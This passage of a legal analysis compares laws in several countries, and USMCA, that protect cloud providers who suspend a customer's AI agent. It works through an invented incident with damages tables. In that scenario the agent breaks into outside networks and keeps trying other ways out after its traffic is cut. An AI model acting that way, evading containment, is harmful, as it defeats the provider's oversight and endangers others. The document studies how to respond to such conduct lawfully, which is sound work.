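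Article 46-2 of South Korea's IT Network Act was still in force after the amendments of December 2024, according to the Korea Communications Commission's contents list (2024). Parliament amended the act again on March 12, 2026, after a series of large data breaches. The law firm BKL's *Amendment to the IT Network Act* (2026) describes criticism that regulators could open an investigation only after the affected company reported a breach. Operators should check the amended text before relying on older translations.

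### Japan's protection against the sender

Japan's 2001 provider liability law protects a provider against claims by the person whose material it blocked, which the EU's Article 7 does not do. According to an outline by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Information Distribution Platform Act* (2025), Japan renamed the law on April 1, 2025, when it added duties for large platforms. The new name is usually shortened to the Information Distribution Platform Act. The law still provides this protection, and the outline lists the same two alternative conditions for it as before.

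In its earlier version, Japan's *Act on the Limitation of Liability of Specified Telecommunications Service Providers* (2001) frees a provider from liability for "any damages incurred by the sender" of information it has blocked (Article 3(2), official translation by Japanese Law Translation). The provider must have gone no further than necessary to stop the information from reaching the public. It must also have either had "adequate grounds" to believe that the information unjustly violated someone's rights or followed a complaint procedure. In that procedure, the provider passes a person's claim of a violation to the sender and asks for consent to the blocking. This condition is met if the sender does not object within seven days of receiving the inquiry.

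A provider can therefore be wrong and still be protected if its belief was well founded. This is stricter than the American good-faith test, which depends mostly on whether the provider was honest. The complaint procedure requires no belief, which helps a provider that cannot judge a dispute between two companies, but seven days is far too long to leave an attacking agent running.

"Any damages" in Article 3(2) should include damages for breach of contract, since the article makes no exception for contracts. But the article protects the host only from claims for damages, and only for the sender's losses. If a clinic's booking system ran on the sender's account, the clinic could still sue the host for its own losses, and Article 3(2) would provide no defense.

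The larger problem for a cloud company is that the law covers only transmissions meant for "unspecified persons", which roughly means the public. A web host qualifies when it serves a customer's public website, but probably not when it rents out a machine for private computing, because nothing on that machine goes to the public. The definition doesn't exclude software, so a program or a set of model weights that anyone can download counts as information, just as a video does.

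These limits exclude most of Case A, since an agent that breaks into a company sends commands to particular computers and not to the public. In Case B, Article 3(2) works well if the account offers a stolen model for public download, because the developer can point to its own rights in the model. The article does not apply if the copy is only stored on the server or runs privately. The complaint procedure also has a weakness in Case B, because the seven days run from the date the account holder *received* the inquiry, which a provider may be unable to prove if the contact details were false.

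Case C fails for a different reason. A customer may offer its chatbot to anyone, but a model that might help make a pathogen has not yet violated any particular person's rights, and Article 3(2) does not cover dangers to the public in general. Even where the article applies, freezing an entire account to stop one public download could go further than necessary.

### Australia's duty to prevent crime

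Australia's *Telecommunications Act 1997* contains the broadest protection in the region for a company that acts without an order. Section 313(1) requires telecom companies to "do their best" to prevent their networks and facilities from being used to commit crimes. Under section 313(5), a company is not liable "to an action or other proceeding for damages" for anything it does in good faith to perform that duty. Both quotations are from the October 2024 compilation of the Act on the Federal Register of Legislation.

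The section applies if someone is using the network in connection with a crime, regardless of what kind of material a customer has stored or whether anyone believes it is objectionable. Breaking into computers is a crime in Australia, so Case A fits easily. The more serious forms of Case C may fit too. Making a biological weapon is a federal crime, and a company that found a user working through the steps with a model's help could say it was preventing that crime. A bare suspicion about the model's abilities is much further from "the commission of offences".

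The bar on damages in section 313(5) is also wide. An action for breach of contract is an action for damages, and the section does not limit who can sue, so the bar should defeat claims by both the customer and the clinic. Section 313(6) extends the protection to the company's employees. As in Japan, a court could still order the company to restore the service.

A customer suspended by mistake would probably argue that there was no crime to prevent and so no duty to perform. I don't think a court should accept this argument. A company that must prevent crimes has to act before it can be certain of them, and the words "good faith" would have very little effect if the protection covered only companies whose suspicions were correct.

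In 2013, Australia's corporate regulator used section 313 to ask internet companies to block the address of a suspected fraud site. The block also took down more than a thousand unrelated websites that shared the address. The broad protection in section 313(5) also covers help given to the authorities, so the owners of those sites could not have recovered damages from internet companies that had complied in good faith. The same thing could happen to cloud customers who share an address with a suspected agent.

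Section 313 applies only to "carriers", which own the networks, and "carriage service providers", which sell communications services to the public over those networks, as internet access companies do. Renting out servers is not by itself a communications service. A cloud company that also sells network connections to the public may qualify for that part of its business, and it could then argue that the section protects it when it cuts an agent's connection. Pausing the agent's machine would be harder to defend on this basis, although the act refers to "facilities" as well as networks.

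The statute also lets carriage service providers suspend service in an emergency if a senior police officer asks. A company should rely on the newest compilation at the Federal Register of Legislation, which dates from October 27, 2026.

### Orders to protect Australia's critical infrastructure

A second Australian statute, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, does cover cloud companies. Its "data storage or processing" sector includes data processing services and services that let users store or back up data, according to the text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal. Its legal protection applies only to companies that obey an order called an action direction.

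Under the June 2026 text from the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), an order requires an incident that has affected, or is likely to affect, critical infrastructure such as a hospital or a power grid. A government minister must personally conclude that the company is "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The minister normally shows the company a draft and gives it 24 hours to respond, but can skip this if the delay would defeat the purpose. The authorization lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can issue another when it expires. Disobeying can lead to two years in prison or a fine, unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply.

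Section 35AW protects a company from any action for damages over what it does in good faith to comply with a government order. The protection extends to its staff, other companies in its group, and contractors that provide services to it, including cloud firms. For example, if the government orders a hospital to isolate an AI system that runs on rented servers, the company that owns the servers is protected when it helps the hospital comply, even though the order does not name it.

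Contract claims are claims for damages, so section 35AW should cover them too. It applies whether the order concerns software, data or a whole machine, because the government may direct a company to do or not do any specified thing. One exception is that the minister may not order "offensive cyber action" against whoever caused the incident. A provider could therefore be ordered to disconnect its own customer's agent, but not to break into the computer of the person who launched it.

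Because a company must be unwilling or unable to act before the government can issue an order, this act gives providers a reason to delay even when hours matter. A provider that immediately freezes an attacking agent on its own judgment gets no order and therefore no protection under the act. If it instead tells the government that it will not act because it fears a lawsuit, it counts as "unwilling" and may receive an order that removes most of that risk.

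The government can send in its own agency if an order would not work and the prime minister and defense minister agree. The agency may copy or delete data, change how a computer works or disconnect it from a network. Companies that must give it access or assistance have the same protection from damages as companies that obey an order. The government can use this last resort only for cybersecurity incidents. Action directions can also cover other kinds of incidents, so they could in principle deal with Case C, but a model's suspected ability is not an incident. If someone had used the model in an attack that was about to overwhelm hospitals, the government would have a much stronger basis for an order.

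### India's hosting exemption

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act 2000, which is often mentioned alongside these laws, is only a hosting exemption for firms the act calls intermediaries. The act's definition of "intermediary" names web hosting companies and is wide enough to cover cloud firms, and its definition of "information" expressly includes software. The act is therefore clear on two points that are uncertain elsewhere, but section 79 does not protect a firm against the customer's claim.

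To keep the exemption, an intermediary must not select or modify the information it transmits, which could make a host afraid to remove anything. As first issued, rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 rules under the act provided that voluntarily removing certain listed kinds of information does not violate this condition. The list included computer code designed to disrupt other computers, so an agent's attack tools might well have qualified. The government has amended the rules several times since.

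The result resembles that of the EU's Article 7. A host that removes some of an agent's code keeps its exemption from claims by the agent's victims but gains no protection from claims by its own customer. The host could argue that section 79 also covers the customer's claim, but the wording gives this little support because it concerns liability for other people's information.

### What the trade agreements promise

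Article 19.17 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020, is much like Section 230. Governments may not impose liability on an interactive computer service for action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that it considers "harmful or objectionable". The same protection covers giving others the technical means to restrict such material. The article does not apply to intellectual property and does not prevent a government from enforcing its criminal law.

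The word "harmful" in the agreement would make a considerable difference to an AI case, because under Section 230 a provider would have to rely on the disputed phrase "otherwise objectionable". A provider that sincerely thinks a model could help someone make a pathogen considers it harmful. Cloud companies should qualify as well, since the agreement defines an interactive computer service much as Section 230 does. The restricted thing must still be "material", and it remains unclear whether running software counts. The agreement makes no exception for contract claims, which fall within the ordinary meaning of "liability".

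A provider cannot invoke the agreement directly in an American court. Under the US statute that implements it, no one except the federal government has "any cause of action or defense" based on the agreement. A provider sued by a suspended customer must rely on Section 230 itself.

The provider could make the more modest argument that "otherwise objectionable" is ambiguous and that a court should read it to include harmful material. American courts prefer to read ambiguous statutes to avoid violating the country's international obligations, a principle that goes back to *Murray v. The Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804). The customer has good grounds to reply that an agreement from 2020 is no evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, and that using the agreement this way comes very close to the kind of defense Congress ruled out. The argument would probably help only a provider that was already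 close to winning.

The agreement also does not stop Congress from repealing Section 230. Repeal might put the United States in breach, and Canada or Mexico could then start a dispute between governments, but that dispute would not protect a provider whose customer had sued in the meantime. Leading members of both parties on the House committee responsible for Section 230 objected to the article in 2019 because they did not want a trade agreement to complicate later changes to the law.

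### Canada, Mexico and the 2026 review

Canada implemented the agreement without creating an equivalent of Section 230(c)(2). A footnote to Article 19.17 allows this by letting a country comply through "existing legal doctrines as applied through judicial decisions" as well as through new laws. Canada can argue that its courts rarely hold a company liable for removing material in good faith, especially where the contract permits it. But a treaty changes private rights in Canada only if legislation implements it, so a Canadian provider facing a contract claim must rely on the contract and ordinary law. At most, it can also ask the judge to interpret unclear law consistently with the agreement.

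Mexico had three extra years, until July 2023, before the article applied to it. An annex requires Mexico to comply effectively and consistently with the free-expression guarantees in its constitution. Mexico does not appear to have passed a general immunity for services that restrict material. But its constitution makes treaties part of the country's supreme law, so a provider has a better chance of relying on the article in a Mexican court than in an American or Canadian one. The provider would argue that a judgment for the customer would amount to Mexico "imposing liability". The customer would answer that the article places a duty on governments and is too general for a judge to apply without a statute.

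The agreement scheduled a joint review for July 1, 2026, for the three governments to decide whether to extend it for another 16 years. If any of them declines, they must review the agreement every year, and the existing text continues until 2036 unless a country withdraws earlier. The review cannot by itself change Article 19.17. To rewrite or delete the article, all three governments would have to agree on an amendment and complete their own legal procedures.

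Article 18 of the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, in force since January 2020, contains a nearly identical promise. In accompanying letters, the two governments agreed that Japan did not have to change its existing liability laws to comply. Those laws include Article 3(2), which covers only public transmissions and mostly concerns violations of someone's rights. The United States therefore accepted as sufficient a law that would not protect a Japanese cloud company in Case A or Case C. An American provider gains no protection from Article 18 either, because Congress passed no statute making it a defense that a company could use in court.

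### The provisions compared

| Provision | Protects | Against | For | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Network Act, Article 46-2 | Data center operators; cloud firms uncertain | Nobody expressly, since it only authorizes the act | Suspending all or part of a service | Expected serious trouble for the data center or other customers, or an official request after a serious incident; matching contract terms; immediate notice |
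| Japan, Information Distribution Platform Act, Article 3(2) | Services that carry information to the public, including web hosts | The sender of the blocked information, for damages only | Blocking information from reaching the public | Adequate grounds to believe it violates someone's rights, or no objection within seven days of an inquiry; no more blocking than necessary |
| Australia, Telecommunications Act, section 313(5) | Telecom companies; cloud firms only if they also sell communications services | Anyone, for damages only | Preventing crimes that use networks or facilities; helping authorities | Good faith |
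| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, section 35AW | Companies under an action direction, their groups and their contractors, including cloud firms | Anyone, for damages only | Complying with the direction or helping another company comply | Good faith; a valid direction |
| India, IT Act, section 79, with Rule 3(1)(d) as issued in 2021 | Intermediaries, probably including cloud firms | People harmed by what customers store, not the customer | Hosting information, even after voluntarily removing some of it | The act's conditions for intermediaries; removal within the listed categories |
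| USMCA, Article 19.17 | Interactive computer services, mostly only through national law | Liability that a member government or its courts would impose | Restricting material the service considers harmful or objectionable; supplying tools to do so | Voluntary action in good faith for the restriction itself |
| US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, Article 18 | Interactive computer services, through national law | The same, for the United States and Japan | The same | The same; Japan's existing laws count as compliance |

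## One suspension worked through, act by act

The incident and figures in this section are invented. A company that tests other firms' security rents machines from an American cloud provider for $2 million per 30-day month and runs an AI agent on them. One Saturday, the provider's monitoring shows the agent scanning and then entering the networks of two outside companies. An engineer at one of those companies sends a complaint.

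- Hour 0: The provider captures the agent's traffic, looks inside the machines' memory, and emails the customer at an address that nobody reads on weekends.
- Hour 1: It cuts all outbound traffic from the machines.
- Hour 12: The agent has been trying other ways out, so the provider freezes the machines.
- Hour 20: It warns two rival cloud companies. The warning lists the agent's internet addresses and methods, names the customer and calls the agent "malicious". Neither rival finds anything on its own network.
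- Hour 30: It copies the machines.
- Hour 50: It deletes the agent's code and working files from the customer's storage.
- Hour 60: The customer finally calls. Both outside companies had agreed to the intrusions as a security test, but nobody had told the engineer who complained.
- Hour 72: The provider has checked this and restores service. Its copy turns out to lack some of the deleted files.

Three days is a tenth of the month, so the customer paid $200,000 for service it mostly did not receive. It also claims $5 million in lost business. Suppose that $3 million of this comes from the outage and $2 million from redoing work because of the missing files. The total of $5.2 million is right only if the $5 million is profit after hosting fees. If it is revenue, the customer would have had to pay the $200,000 to earn it, so also refunding that fee would count the same money twice.

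The table applies US law, assumes that CISA 2015 is in force, and gives the provider a contract like AWS's.

| Act | Likeliest claim | Best protection | Weakest element | Would it end the case early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the workload | Unlawful interception | CISA 2015's monitoring immunity | Whether a rented machine's memory is part of the provider's own system | Probably for network traffic; less likely for memory without written consent |
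| Cutting outbound traffic | Breach of contract; interference | The suspension clause; Section 230(c)(2)(A) for interference | Whether the provider acted "reasonably" for the whole 72 hours | Interference, perhaps; contract, only in part |
| Freezing the machines | Breach of contract; interference | The same | Why a freeze was necessary after the traffic cut | Less likely than for the traffic cut |
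| Warning two rivals | Defamation; breach of privacy terms | CISA 2015's sharing immunity | The customer's name and the word "malicious" | For the technical details, probably; for the rest, no |
| Copying the machines | Conversion; breach of contract | CISA 2015's monitoring immunity, which includes possessing data | How long the provider keeps the copy, and for what use | Probably |
| Deleting files | Conversion; breach of contract | Section 230(c)(2)(A), but the fit is poor | Whether destroying data "restricts" access to it | No |

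### The outage

The provider has a good defense for cutting the traffic at hour 1, because the customer cannot deny what the agent did. The customer's legal complaint would have to admit the intrusions or conspicuously omit them. If it admits them, a judge can compare them with the suspension clause right away. The customer would then have to argue that no reasonable provider would have seen a security risk, even though an engineer at one of the targets had complained.

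The customer has a stronger argument about hour 40. By then the provider had sent one email but had not called, and the customer can plausibly allege that a reasonable provider would have. So the contract claim probably survives in part, which is enough to start discovery.

The freeze needs its own justification because the provider had already cut the agent off from the outside world. The agent's attempts to find another way out provide a good one. Without them, the provider's best reason would be to preserve the evidence in memory, which would justify pausing the machines long enough to copy them, but not freezing them for 60 hours.

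In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230(c)(2)(A) could well defeat the interference claim early, unless the provider sells its own security-testing agent and the customer plausibly alleges that the provider wanted to hurt a rival.

### The warning to rivals

The warning's technical details were mostly right, even though it was wrong about the customer. Under the U.S. Code, a method of exploiting a vulnerability is a cyber threat indicator whether or not the person using it had permission. Scanning for vulnerabilities also counts if it is associated with a "known or suspected" threat. But the definition of malicious command and control requires unauthorized access or use, so a description of how the customer steered its agent may not fit that category.

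The customer's name and the word "malicious" are harder to defend as technical details, because rivals could have searched their logs for the addresses without either. CISA 2015 also does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists, which is another reason to leave names out. In this incident the mistake would probably cost little, because neither rival acted on the warning. The antitrust claim is also weak, because the companies never agreed to do anything.

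The protections for inspecting, warning and copying all depend on CISA 2015, which could lapse again on December 11. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that when the law lapsed in 2025, companies kept sharing information but did so more slowly, and some consulted lawyers more often before sharing. On a weekend, waiting for legal review could easily delay a warning by a day or two.

### The deletion

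None of the protections fits the deletion well, and the contract lets the provider suspend access, not destroy files.

The provider also has no good practical reason for the deletion. It had frozen the machines 38 hours earlier, so the agent's code could not run. The deletion made nobody safer and added $2 million to the claim.

### What happens to the $5.2 million

The firm's exposure depends as much on the contract's limits on damages as on the immunities. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and exclude legal costs.

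| Claims that survive | Fees | Outage losses | Deletion losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract claim, if the terms exclude lost profits | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Contract claim, if the customer negotiated that exclusion away | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Tort claims only, if no contractual limit applies | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Conversion claim over the deletion only, if no contractual limit applies | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

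A contract claim under standard terms is worth at most $200,000, less than the lawsuit would probably cost. But a customer that spends $24 million a year on hosting may well have negotiated better terms. If those terms let it recover lost profits, a cap of twelve months' fees would not reduce the claim, which is far below $24 million.

If only tort claims survive, the customer can't claim the refund, because it depends on the contract. The customer can still claim for lost business unless the contract's exclusion covers every kind of claim. Many exclusions do, although courts in some states refuse to enforce them for deliberate wrongdoing. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. Interference and conversion claims are more dangerous because they can lead to punitive damages, which the table leaves out.

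Judging the deletion separately helps the provider if its other defenses succeed, because it limits the claim to about $2 million. But damages for conversion usually depend on the value of the property, not on lost business. If the missing files had included the only copy of a valuable model, the deletion claim could exceed all the others combined. If a complete copy had existed elsewhere, the deletion claim would have been worth almost nothing.

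### If the danger is biological

Now suppose the customer's model appears to be helping a user design a pathogen but does not attack any computer. It later turns out to be doing lawful vaccine research. The sums involved are the same, but CISA 2015 does not apply here, so the provider loses its best protection for inspecting, warning and copying.

The Stored Communications Act still allows some of what the provider might do with stored files and account records, but no obvious exception covers capturing live traffic, because the model does not threaten the provider's network. The safest basis for keeping a copy would be a preservation request from a government agency.

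The outage claims would depend on the meaning of two disputed phrases, "security risk" in the contract and "otherwise objectionable" in Section 230. On the second phrase, the customer could argue that Congress wanted to protect users from offensive material, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, and that a research model used only by a company's own scientists offends none of them. If the model answers questions from the public, the provider should rely mainly on the protection for publishers.

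Published guidance on incidents is broader than CISA 2015. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, defines an incident to include a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of acceptable-use policies. A provider whose published rules forbid helping anyone make a pathogen can therefore respond to a violation with the same procedure it uses for an intrusion. Doing so gives the provider no immunity, but it helps show that the provider acted carefully and enforced an existing rule.

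### If a government order arrives at hour 10

A government order helps the provider only from the moment it arrives, and only for what it requires. Suppose the customer is a foreign company and, ten hours into the 72-hour suspension, the government orders the provider under IEEPA to stop serving it. If the fees and outage losses build up evenly, about $440,000 of them comes from the first ten hours and $2.76 million from the rest. The order should defeat the claim for the $2.76 million. The provider would still have to defend against the claim for the first ten hours, and against the $2 million claim for the deletion unless the order required that too. If it didn't, the provider's exposure would fall from $5.2 million to about $2.4 million.

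The provider can still invoke Section 230(c)(2)(A) for those first ten hours because it acted voluntarily. Its records should therefore show that it cut the traffic before it heard from the government.

If an FBI agent only phones at hour 10, the exposure stays at $5.2 million, although the call is good evidence that the provider's suspicion was honest. The agent could not turn the request into an order by citing CISA 2015, because nothing in that act permits a federal agency to require a company to hand over information (section 1507(h) of the U.S. Code).

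### If the servers and customer are in Germany or South Korea

In Germany, the provider would owe the customer a statement of reasons by hour 1. It could probably avoid contract damages for the traffic cut by proving that it took proper care, but not for the deletion. It also could not count on reducing the claim to $200,000, because German courts are stricter than American courts about standard terms that limit liability, even in contracts between businesses.

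In South Korea, even a provider that counts as a data center operator would need a request from the science ministry or KISA, because the agent threatened only outside networks. The rule also requires a serious security incident to have occurred, and a test that both companies had agreed to may not be one. The provider would have to argue that it could rely on the requesting agency's judgment. The rule does not permit the deletion.

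### Recording the reasons at the time

A court will judge the provider's good faith largely from what its staff wrote during those 72 hours. The record should show:

- when each alert and complaint arrived, and from whom;
- what staff observed, kept apart from what they inferred;
- which published rule the agent appeared to break;
- which innocent explanations staff checked, and how;
- any danger to the provider's own network, as well as to outsiders;
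- which narrower steps staff considered, and why those were not enough;
- who made each decision, and whether that person had a role in selling a competing product;
- every attempt to reach the customer.

The provider in the invented incident failed mainly on the fourth item. NIST advises companies to consider known false positives before declaring an incident. A security test is the most obvious innocent explanation for an agent that breaks into networks. This agent also stayed within two companies' networks, as it would in an agreed test. A phone call to either company's head of security might have settled the question within an hour.

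M3AAWG's *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), a guide from an industry group, recommends a searchable ticketing system that stamps each report with the date and time. It also advises hosts to confirm that a complaint is valid and to tell the customer which terms it may have broken, partly to protect themselves from litigation. The guide gives port scanning its lowest priority and stealing data from a network its second highest, so the host's record should show when an agent moved from scanning to theft.

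NIST adds that companies should protect the integrity of these records and limit who can see them. It accepts that many incidents don't need formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. A provider that has suspended a $24 million customer should expect a lawsuit, so it should follow those procedures anyway. NIST's *Incident Response* web page lists guides to these procedures and to collecting evidence from cloud systems.

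The clearest sign of failure is a record in which every reason was added after the customer complained. Another is a log in which the firm repeatedly calls the agent "malicious" without describing what the agent did.

### Choosing reversible steps first

NIST distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes its causes and can include deleting malware. Containment comes first, and most of it is reversible. A provider could start by blocking traffic to the apparent victims, then cut all outbound traffic, and freeze the machines only if the agent keeps trying to get out. The M3AAWG guide says hosts must be able to shut down services without full termination, for example by turning off only a spammer's ability to send email.

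An even milder option is to redirect the agent to an isolated environment and watch what it does. In the invented incident, this might have revealed that the agent was following a test plan. But NIST warns that delaying containment in this way can let an attacker compromise other systems, and it advises talking to the legal department first. A provider that knowingly lets an intrusion continue could also face claims from the victims, so this option makes sense only if the agent can no longer reach them.

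The provider should not delete anything until it has tested its copy by restoring a machine from it. Earlier deletion may be justified if keeping the data is illegal, or if the rightful owner of a stolen model asks for the deletion. M3AAWG treats fraudulent accounts as a special case and says their holders should not be able to retrieve their data. That supports refusing to return the model in Case B, but does not require the provider to destroy it.

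Staff have gone too far if they cannot say how they would return the customer's system to its state before the suspension. The provider in the invented incident discovered that it had gone too far only when it tried to restore the deleted files.

### Getting consent in the contract

The provider could have avoided much of the legal uncertainty with a clause such as this one:

> The customer consents in writing to the provider (a) monitoring any system on the account, including the memory of running machines; (b) limiting or freezing any such system, even if this makes it temporarily unusable, when the provider suspects in good faith that it endangers any computer, network or person; (c) keeping a secure copy for investigation and restoration; and (d) giving other firms technical details of the danger. The provider will not delete the customer's data without seven days' notice, unless the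 law or the data's owner requires it.

The words "in writing", "memory" and "temporarily unusable" deal with the gaps in CISA 2015. "Or person" covers the biological case. "Suspects in good faith" replaces "reasonably determines", so the customer would have to show that the provider was dishonest, not just careless. Large customers will probably resist that change, and might accept it only in return for a strict time limit on each suspension. British and German courts could also refuse to enforce it as a standard term.

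Customers have some reason to agree, because NIST suggests that companies consider authorizing their cloud providers to contain certain attacks automatically. The contract should also require customers to announce security tests of outside networks in advance and to supply a phone number that someone answers at any hour. Those two requirements would probably have prevented the dispute.

A customer can consent only for what it owns or controls. The files deleted in the incident may have included confidential findings about the two tested companies, which had agreed to the test but not to anything the provider did.

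This preparation fails if the security team does not know which contract applies before it suspends a system, because a negotiated agreement may override the standard clause.

### When to ask for a written order

A provider with strong evidence of an ongoing attack should block the traffic without waiting for an order. It should ask for an order when an official wants more than the provider's evidence justifies, such as a longer freeze, a deletion or the suspension of a second customer. The order should name the law it relies on, the machines it covers, the steps it requires and the date it ends. If the official cannot name a law, the provider should treat the request as a tip and decide for itself whether to act.

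An order can also cover less than the provider wants to do, in which case the provider should record a separate reason for each additional step.

A provider that records only "government request" in its log weakens its claim to have acted voluntarily, because the entry suggests that the provider did not make its own decision. The entry also does not identify an order that would protect the provider instead.

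### Reviewing and lifting the suspension

NIST suggests deciding how long each containment measure should last. Its examples range from an emergency fix that must end within hours to a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks. A provider could review a full suspension after 4 hours, after 12 hours and then daily. Someone who did not make the original decision should do each review. When the suspension begins, staff should write down what evidence would end it.

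The provider should contact the customer through several channels, as M3AAWG recommends. If the customer says it had permission, the provider should confirm this with the network owners using contact details it finds independently, because a thief could supply a false letter and phone number.

The provider can then restore service in stages, first with outbound traffic limited to the agreed test targets and then without restrictions. NIST recommends monitoring restored systems and writing a report on the incident and the response. The provider should also send a correction to everyone it warned. Under CISA 2015, a company that receives a threat indicator must obey lawful restrictions that the sender placed on its use. The provider could therefore have told the rivals in its original warning to check their own logs before acting and to stop using the information if the provider withdrew it.

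The customer will want the copy destroyed, but the provider may need it as evidence in a lawsuit. The best solution is probably for the provider to lock the copy away, give the customer whatever it needs from it, and agree with the customer on a date for destroying it.

A review process is failing if a deadline passes without a decision, or if the provider keeps changing its reason for the suspension. A provider that first cites an intrusion, then a billing problem, and then a general concern about the customer's model gives the customer evidence of pretext.

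A prompt review would also have prevented most of the financial loss. If someone had phoned the customer at hour 1 and the provider had restored service at hour 12 without deleting anything, the fees and lost business would have come to about $530,000 instead of $5.2 million.
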